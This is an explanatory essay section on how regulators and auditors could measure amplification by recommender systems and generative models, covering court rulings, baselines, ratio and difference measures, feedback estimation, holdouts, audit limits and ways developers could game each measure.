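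Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court used this reasoning against a platform. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge" to her. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for other people's content, did not block her mother's claims. It added that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the videos, a distinction that resembles the third meaning of amplification.

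Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of extremist content, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. A New York appeals court also ruled for the platforms in a 2025 case about a mass shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that Section 230 protects recommendations if they are other people's content, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the platform's own speech.

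In an interview with EU DisinfoLab, Marc Faddoul of the research group AI Forensics compares a platform ranking posts to an editor choosing stories for a front page. He concludes that platforms should bear more responsibility for ranking posts than for hosting them. The comparison can also help platforms in US courts, because the Constitution protects editors' choices.

The courts in these cases asked who was speaking and whether Section 230 applied. None of the rulings required measuring amplification, meaning how many more people saw a video than would have seen it under another algorithm. A 2024 California law doesn't require that measurement either. It restricts feeds based on minors' personal data unless a parent consents, whatever those feeds promote. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued, partly because such a feed may or may not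 be expressive, depending on how it works.

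## What an amplification standard could measure

European law tells some companies to limit feedback loops and the risks of their recommendations, but it doesn't say how much amplification is too much. A technical standard could supply a formula, a baseline and a limit. It might require, for example, that the share of men in a generator's pictures of any occupation stay within five percentage points of the share in its training data. The case for such a standard rests on four premises:

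1. A defensible baseline exists.
2. The excess over that baseline comes from the model.
3. The excess is a fair sign of harm.
4. An auditor can measure it.

The argument needs all four. For instance, a regulator would have no reason to limit an excess that was perfectly measured but unrelated to harm.

### A baseline needs a purpose

Training data is the most convenient baseline, but it isn't a moral norm. Suppose a hiring tool learns from 20 years of decisions by managers who turned down most women. A rule that kept the tool's choices close to those decisions would require it to keep turning women down, and a developer who corrected the bias would break the rule. A rule that only barred the tool from increasing the bias would allow the correction, but it would still accept the original discrimination as a starting point.

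Other baselines can give equally odd results. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) counts items that carry warnings, such as one for blood and gore, and compares what several recommenders suggest with each user's history. On one of its two datasets, choosing items at random amplified sensitive content the most, while the personalized system suggested less of it than people's histories contained. Random selection doesn't favor gore, but it shows gore to people who have avoided it. If the baseline were the whole catalog instead, random selection would by definition amplify nothing on average.

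Both comparisons are valid. The user's history is the better baseline for a rule meant to protect people from content they avoid, and the catalog is better for a rule about treating creators fairly. Many specific purposes therefore have a defensible baseline, but a standard for "amplification" in general would provide no basis for choosing one.

### Five properties of a usable measure

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray and colleagues argue that any measure of amplification by a recommender system should have five properties:

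- It defines the content of interest, including how people or software identify it.
- It names the baseline algorithm.
- It counts impressions, meaning how often people saw the content.
- It separates the algorithm's effect from that of user behavior.
- It states the time horizon.

They prefer impressions to likes or shares because users have little control over which posts appear in their feeds, whereas likes and shares mostly reflect what users do. They consider the first three properties fairly easy to satisfy and the last two hard.

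The length of a test matters because people adapt. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adjust to a new algorithm. When Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. A test that ended after a week would have missed the switch, as would one that counted only health and politics. Stray and colleagues suspect that researchers may only be able to estimate short-run effects, since a platform's users and competitors keep reacting. A standard could account for this by requiring a new measurement every few months.

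### Separating the algorithm from its users

If posts from one party reach more people, the ranking may favor that party or its supporters may click more. Companies can separate these explanations with randomized tests. Outsiders can instead set the users' behavior in advance. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) did this on X with 1,120 accounts run by a language model. Each account played one of 14 invented people with set political views. It browsed both the algorithmic and the chronological feed every day from November 5 to 28, 2024, and the model decided whether to like a post, read the replies, follow the author or move on.

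Eighty accounts shared each persona and followed the same behavioral instructions, but some gave X a different age, location or gendered name. Any systematic difference between those accounts and the rest therefore had to come from how X responded to the changed detail. The changes had almost no effect when averaged over all personas. But 26 of 252 effects on individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they often pointed in opposite directions. A standard that tested only the average could pass a platform that treated particular groups differently.

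Morosini and colleagues measured the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone, because X's algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Their invented people also never changed their minds, whereas in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of the algorithm changed whom real people followed and some of their political views. Holding behavior constant leaves out part of this influence, which is one of the main reasons to worry about algorithms. The assumption that the excess comes from the model therefore holds best for a narrow, immediate effect, and a regulator who wanted to measure the total effect would need a long experiment on real people.

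### When an excess is harmful

A model with an excess of zero can still be unjust, as the hiring tool shows. The tool may even do more damage than the managers it copied. If 50 companies buy it, an applicant it undervalues loses a chance at all 50, whereas 50 managers would probably have made different mistakes.

An excess can also be an improvement. Suppose four out of five people label a blurry photograph "cat" and one labels it "dog". If the animal is a cat, a model that always answers "cat" raises that label's share from 80% to 100% by removing an error. Suppose instead that four out of five people support a tax and one opposes it. A chatbot that always supports the tax also raises the majority's share by 20 points, but it does so by dropping an opinion that people hold. Any formula that uses only the shares gives both cases the same score.

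When a question has a correct answer, a standard could measure accuracy for each group, which is a better test than the excess. When there is no correct answer, as with political opinions or pictures of "a doctor", a large excess is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation. It isn't proof of a problem, because the developer may have narrowed the answers on purpose, for example to avoid insults.

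### Five candidate measures

The measures below cover the main ways a pattern can grow. None of them works for every system.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Who could compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the training data | Output share − training share | Labeled training data and a sample of outputs | The developer, or outsiders if the data are public | Skew already in the data; effects after release |
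| Loss of variety or rare cases | 1 − (variety of outputs ÷ variety of baseline) | Many outputs per prompt and a reference set | Anyone with access to the model and the reference set | Skew between common groups; whether the lost outputs were mistakes |
| Exposure against a comparison system | (Reach with the system ÷ reach with the comparison) − 1 | Impressions from two random groups of equal size, or from test accounts | The platform; outsiders less precisely | Skew that both systems share |
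| Feedback strength | Change in the next prediction ÷ change in the current one | Successive models, or predictions with added noise | The operator, or an auditor with access to its models | Skew that doesn't feed back; whether the underlying signal is fair |
| Human-made share of new training data | Human-made items ÷ all new items | Records of where each item came from | The developer | Skew in the human data; skew that each model adds |

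In *What's in an Algorithm?* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Luca Belli and Marlena Wisniak propose "nutrition labels" for social media feeds. Amplification has no obvious unit like the grams on a food label, so they suggest dividing an author's impressions by the number of followers and posts, then comparing impressions among followers with impressions among everyone else. If two authors have the same total impressions but one gets 90% of them from non-followers and the other 50%, Belli and Wisniak consider the first more amplified.

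This approach needs no comparison system, so it is much easier to run than an experiment. But it assumes that only reach among followers is natural and that the platform chose to show the post to everyone else. Non-followers also see a post when their friends reshare it, and Belli and Wisniak acknowledge that these impressions could count as either natural reach or amplification.

### Points, ratios and odds

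A standard has to specify how to compare the output with the baseline, even when everyone agrees on what both are. In the earlier example of the image generator, men's share of doctors rose from 60% in the training data to 75% in the pictures, a difference of 15 percentage points. The ratio is 75 / 60 = 1.25, so men appear 25% more often. The odds of drawing a man double, from 1.5 to 1 (60:40) to 3 to 1 (75:25).

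The ratio also depends on which group the standard counts. If men's share rises from 60% to 75%, their ratio is 75 / 60 = 1.25, a rise of 25%. Women's share then falls from 40% to 25%, so their ratio is 25 / 40 = 0.625, a fall of 37.5%. The other two measures give changes of the same size for both groups: each share moves by 15 points, and the odds double for men and halve for women. A developer reporting the ratio would prefer to use the figure for men because it shows a smaller change.

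Each method can single out a different change as the worst:

| Change in share | Difference | Ratio | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 points | 1.04 | 5.2 |

Morosini and colleagues found that toxic posts had the largest relative increase in X's algorithmic feed, at 39.2%. But they made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed, so their share rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The share of political posts rose by only 14.2%, but from 38%, which is an increase of about 5.4 points. A limit on ratios would therefore flag toxic posts first, while a limit on differences would flag political posts first.

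Percentage points are the easiest measure to relate to people's experience, because an increase of 5.4 points means about five more political posts in every hundred. Odds are more natural for preference training and repeated selection, because both processes multiply the odds. The safest rule would require companies to publish both shares and the sample size, so that anyone could calculate the other measures.

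### How ratios fail near zero

A ratio becomes useless when its denominator is almost nothing. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols by 60 officers, using a generative model trained on past crime locations to choose where they went. They assigned each crime to a racial group according to the makeup of its neighborhood, then divided the detection rate for the Black group by the rate for the white group. The results for Baltimore were:

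| Year | Average ratio | Average difference in detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.952 | −3.1 points |
| 2018 | 0.079 | −14.2 points |
| 2019 | 15,714 | +1.6 points |

The year 2019 was by far the most extreme when measured by the ratio, but the mildest when measured by the difference. The ratio was so high because the simulated officers detected almost no crimes in the white group.

The exact figure probably means even less than that. Baltimore's data had about 4,000 crimes a month in 2019. With even one detected crime in the white group, a month's ratio would have stayed below roughly 4,000, but the highest monthly ratio was 35,582. The program most likely replaced zero with a tiny number. If so, the size of the ratio depends mostly on that number.

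Barman and Barman deny that the extreme values come from an unstable model. But two of their other tests of Baltimore in 2019, apparently with the same settings, gave ratios of 0.087 and 0.513, which point the other way. When they rebalanced the training data by race, the skew changed direction without getting smaller, with the ratio going from 0.513 to 3.106 and the difference from −3.3 points to +3.3.

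Their "Bias Amplification Score" multiplies the difference between the groups by a measure of inequality, without comparing either to a baseline. It therefore measures disparity, but can't show whether the patrol model increased or reduced it.

A common way to avoid division by zero is to add a constant to the numerator and denominator of the ratio. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) counts how often an account appears per 1,000 posts in the feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts, adds 1, and divides by the figure for politically balanced accounts plus 1. The result then depends on the unit. Suppose an account appears twice per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and 0.2 times in balanced ones. It appears ten times as often in the left-leaning feeds, an increase of 900%. With the added constant, the increase is 3 / 1.2 − 1, or 150%. Counted per 10,000 posts, the same data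 give 21 / 3 − 1, or 600%.

Differences can be calculated even when the baseline is zero. Morosini and colleagues used them for daily comparisons because an account often saw no toxic posts in its chronological feed on a given day. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also measures the amplification of individual Twitter accounts by subtraction. But accounts that already appear frequently dominate the resulting list. An account that goes from 1,000 appearances to 1,100 counts as twice as amplified as one that goes from 1 to 51.

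### Estimating feedback from three models

All these comparisons describe a skew at one moment, while feedback strength also indicates where the skew is heading. Hardt shows that an auditor can calculate feedback strength from three successive models without knowing the quality of the items or what would have happened without predictions.

In Hardt's linear model, each new prediction is a fixed signal plus β times the previous prediction. Subtracting one round from the next cancels the signal, which leaves

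β = (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction)

If people would watch the video for one minute without any predictions and β is 0.8, the first three models predict 1.00, 1.80 and 2.44 minutes. The auditor can recover β by dividing the second change by the first, 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. The auditor can then recover the signal, 1.80 − 0.8 × 1.00 = 1 minute, and predict that retraining will settle at five minutes long before it does. For many items with the same β, the auditor estimates β by multiplying each item's two changes together, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes. If the developer penalizes large predictions with weight δ, the auditor must also multiply the result by 1 + δ.

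The subtraction works only if the signal stays the same from round to round. In the table below, people's own interest in the video changes slightly.

| What happened | Three predictions | Estimated β | True β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest stayed the same | 1.00, 1.80, 2.44 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Interest rose by 0.2 minutes before the third model | 1.00, 1.80, 2.64 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| Interest fell by 0.2 minutes before the third model | 1.00, 1.80, 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
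| Interest rose by 0.1 minutes each round | 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second row, an auditor would wrongly conclude that retraining will never settle. In the last row there is no feedback, but an ordinary trend looks like feedback strong enough to keep predictions growing forever. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the environment changes, unless the auditor knows something about how it changes.

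The estimate also becomes unreliable once retraining has nearly settled, because the auditor is then dividing one tiny change in predictions by another, and random error in the training data can be larger than both. The method therefore works best in the first few rounds after release, when auditors are least likely to be monitoring the model.

Adding a little randomness solves the problem of trends. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose nudging each prediction up or down by a small random amount before using it. If a nudge of +0.1 raises the next prediction by 0.08 on average, β is 0.8. A trend affects predictions nudged up and down alike, so it doesn't bias the estimate. The typical error is roughly

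natural variation in predictions / (size of the nudges × √number of predictions)

With natural variation of 0.5, nudges of 0.25 and 100,000 predictions, that is about 0.006, which is precise enough for nearly any purpose.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on logs from a search engine's classifier. They added artificial feedback to the logs, and the method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. The test shows that the method can work at a realistic scale, but they didn't detect a real feedback loop with it. The method could miss an effect that takes months to appear, or one that passes between items, as when a promoted video draws viewers away from another. Only the operator can add the noise, so a standard would have to require operators to do so.

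### Holdouts and independently collected data

A holdout is a randomly chosen group for which the operator doesn't use the model. It comes closest to showing what would happen without the model because, apart from the model, it differs from the other group only by chance. For example, Twitter's holdout was the 1% of users who had a newest-first timeline.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out the idea for medical risk scores. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If the score were retrained on women whom doctors had treated because of their earlier scores, it would make high risks look low. In the proposed scheme, some women receive ordinary care without a score, and the developer trains the next version only on them.

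Women who received a score but no aspirin can't serve as the comparison, because doctors usually had a reason not to treat them. The holdout has to be random and planned in advance.

A holdout can also expose influence that a calibration check would miss. In an example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, retraining settles on an accurate score of 30% for a patient whose untreated risk is 50%, so doctors treat the patient too mildly. Half of similar patients in a holdout would fall ill.

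People who are held out don't benefit from the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not using a holdout can be less ethical, because an inaccurate score then harms everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using holdouts grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the total harm, or half as much per person. With a method that leaves a lasting error in the score, the harm per person doesn't fall as the population grows.

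The argument is convincing when a score clearly helps and retraining clearly damages it, but it doesn't settle whether patients should have to consent. A holdout is easier to justify when a system has no proven benefit to withhold, as with much predictive policing. Each month, a city could patrol some randomly chosen map squares without the software.

Small holdouts are often too imprecise. If 2% of patients have a complication, a holdout of 1,000 would contain about 20 cases, but chance could easily make it 12 or 28. People can also contaminate a holdout by influencing each other. Stray and colleagues suggest testing new algorithms one country at a time, which reduces the contamination but leaves fewer units to compare.

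The other practical test is to compare a model with data collected independently of it. Surveys of crime victims don't depend on where police patrol, and text written before a chatbot's release can't have been influenced by it. If a policing model's predictions match police records but increasingly diverge from repeated victim surveys, its operator should suspect a feedback loop.

Independent data alone can't establish the cause. Oakland's drug arrests already differed sharply from estimated drug use before anyone ran the simulated software on them. An auditor needs surveys from before and after the software's introduction, preferably in places with and without it. This is slower than reading a company's logs, but it lets the auditor test the recorded data instead of assuming they are accurate.

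### What auditors can see

An outsider can measure an image generator's output by requesting pictures and counting them. Estimating a share near 75% to within one percentage point takes about 7,200 pictures. The outsider can then easily compare the result with labor statistics, but usually can't compare it with the training data, because few companies publish theirs.

Social media feeds are harder to check. In 2023, Belli and Wisniak noted that platforms gave outsiders almost no data on impressions. Test accounts like those used on X avoid this problem, but they show the feeds of invented users rather than real ones.

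Even auditors hired by a company can struggle to assess its systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, including checks on whether users' settings change their recommendations. YouTube's auditors, from EY, inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that they worked. TikTok's auditors, from KPMG, said they couldn't reach a conclusion for the whole period because they lacked evidence about all the changes made to the system. The reports on Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical methods and reached nearly identical conclusions, although the platforms differ.

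If KPMG could not establish what had changed in TikTok's system, an auditor could hardly calculate how much amplification each change had caused. A standard would first have to require companies to keep old models, a log of changes and a permanent holdout. An auditor could then plausibly measure the excess, which is otherwise possible mainly for systems that outsiders can query freely.

### Passing one test and failing another

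Suppose 60% of the doctors in an image generator's training data are men. If the generator also draws men in 60% of its pictures of doctors, but gives every man the same white hair and glasses, it would pass a test for excess, meaning overrepresentation relative to the training data, but fail a test for variety. A generator that draws men 75% of the time and is never retrained would fail the test for excess, even though it has no feedback and uses no synthetic data.

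A bank's model that has stopped changing after repeated retraining can match its latest data perfectly and treat applicants in varied ways, so it would pass tests of both. But it may still have caused many of the defaults it predicts, and only a test of feedback or a holdout would reveal this.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as a term for failures that leave every monitored measure looking normal. One case comes from Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the loss of diversity. Whether that loss was harmful depends on what the agents were supposed to produce.

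Combining the measures into one score would let a good result on one offset a bad result on another. Setting a separate limit for each measure is more work, but a company couldn't pass by doing well on average.

### How a developer could game each measure

A developer could meet a limit on excess over the training data by making the data more skewed. Suppose men make up 60% of the doctors in the training data and 75% of those in the generator's output. Adding pictures of male doctors until the data reaches 70% would cut the excess from 15 points to 5, even if the output stayed the same. A developer could also correct only the 20 occupations in the official test. Regulators could counter the first tactic by using a fixed, dated copy of the data as the baseline, and the second by keeping some test prompts secret.

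Variety is easy to fake with randomness. A chatbot could vary its wording while repeating the same idea, or add a few nonsensical answers that score as highly original. The test should therefore count only acceptable answers and compare their meaning.

The weak point of an exposure measure is the comparison system. A platform could compare its feed with an unusually bad one, or give both feeds the same boost so that the boost cancels out. Under Belli and Wisniak's measure, it could urge users to follow an account it wanted to promote, and later impressions would count as reaching followers. Even an honest company can make a test less useful by optimizing for it. Huszár and colleagues report that Twitter used differences between the holdout group and other users to improve its ranking, so the experiment itself partly changed the system being studied.

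A developer could hide feedback by stopping retraining during the audit or by concealing the penalty on large predictions. With β at 1.2 and a penalty weight of 0.5, each change between successive models is 0.8 times the previous one. An auditor who didn't know about the penalty would report a feedback strength of 0.8 and miss that the loop would diverge without it.

The human-made share depends almost entirely on how the developer labels its data. A developer could count chatbot text as human after a light edit, or buy a large amount of cheap human writing on irrelevant subjects. Reaching 50% that way would do little for the topics where the data is still synthetic. An auditor would have to check the share within each topic and trace a random sample of items to their sources. Tracing them is possible only if the developer recorded the sources when it collected the data.
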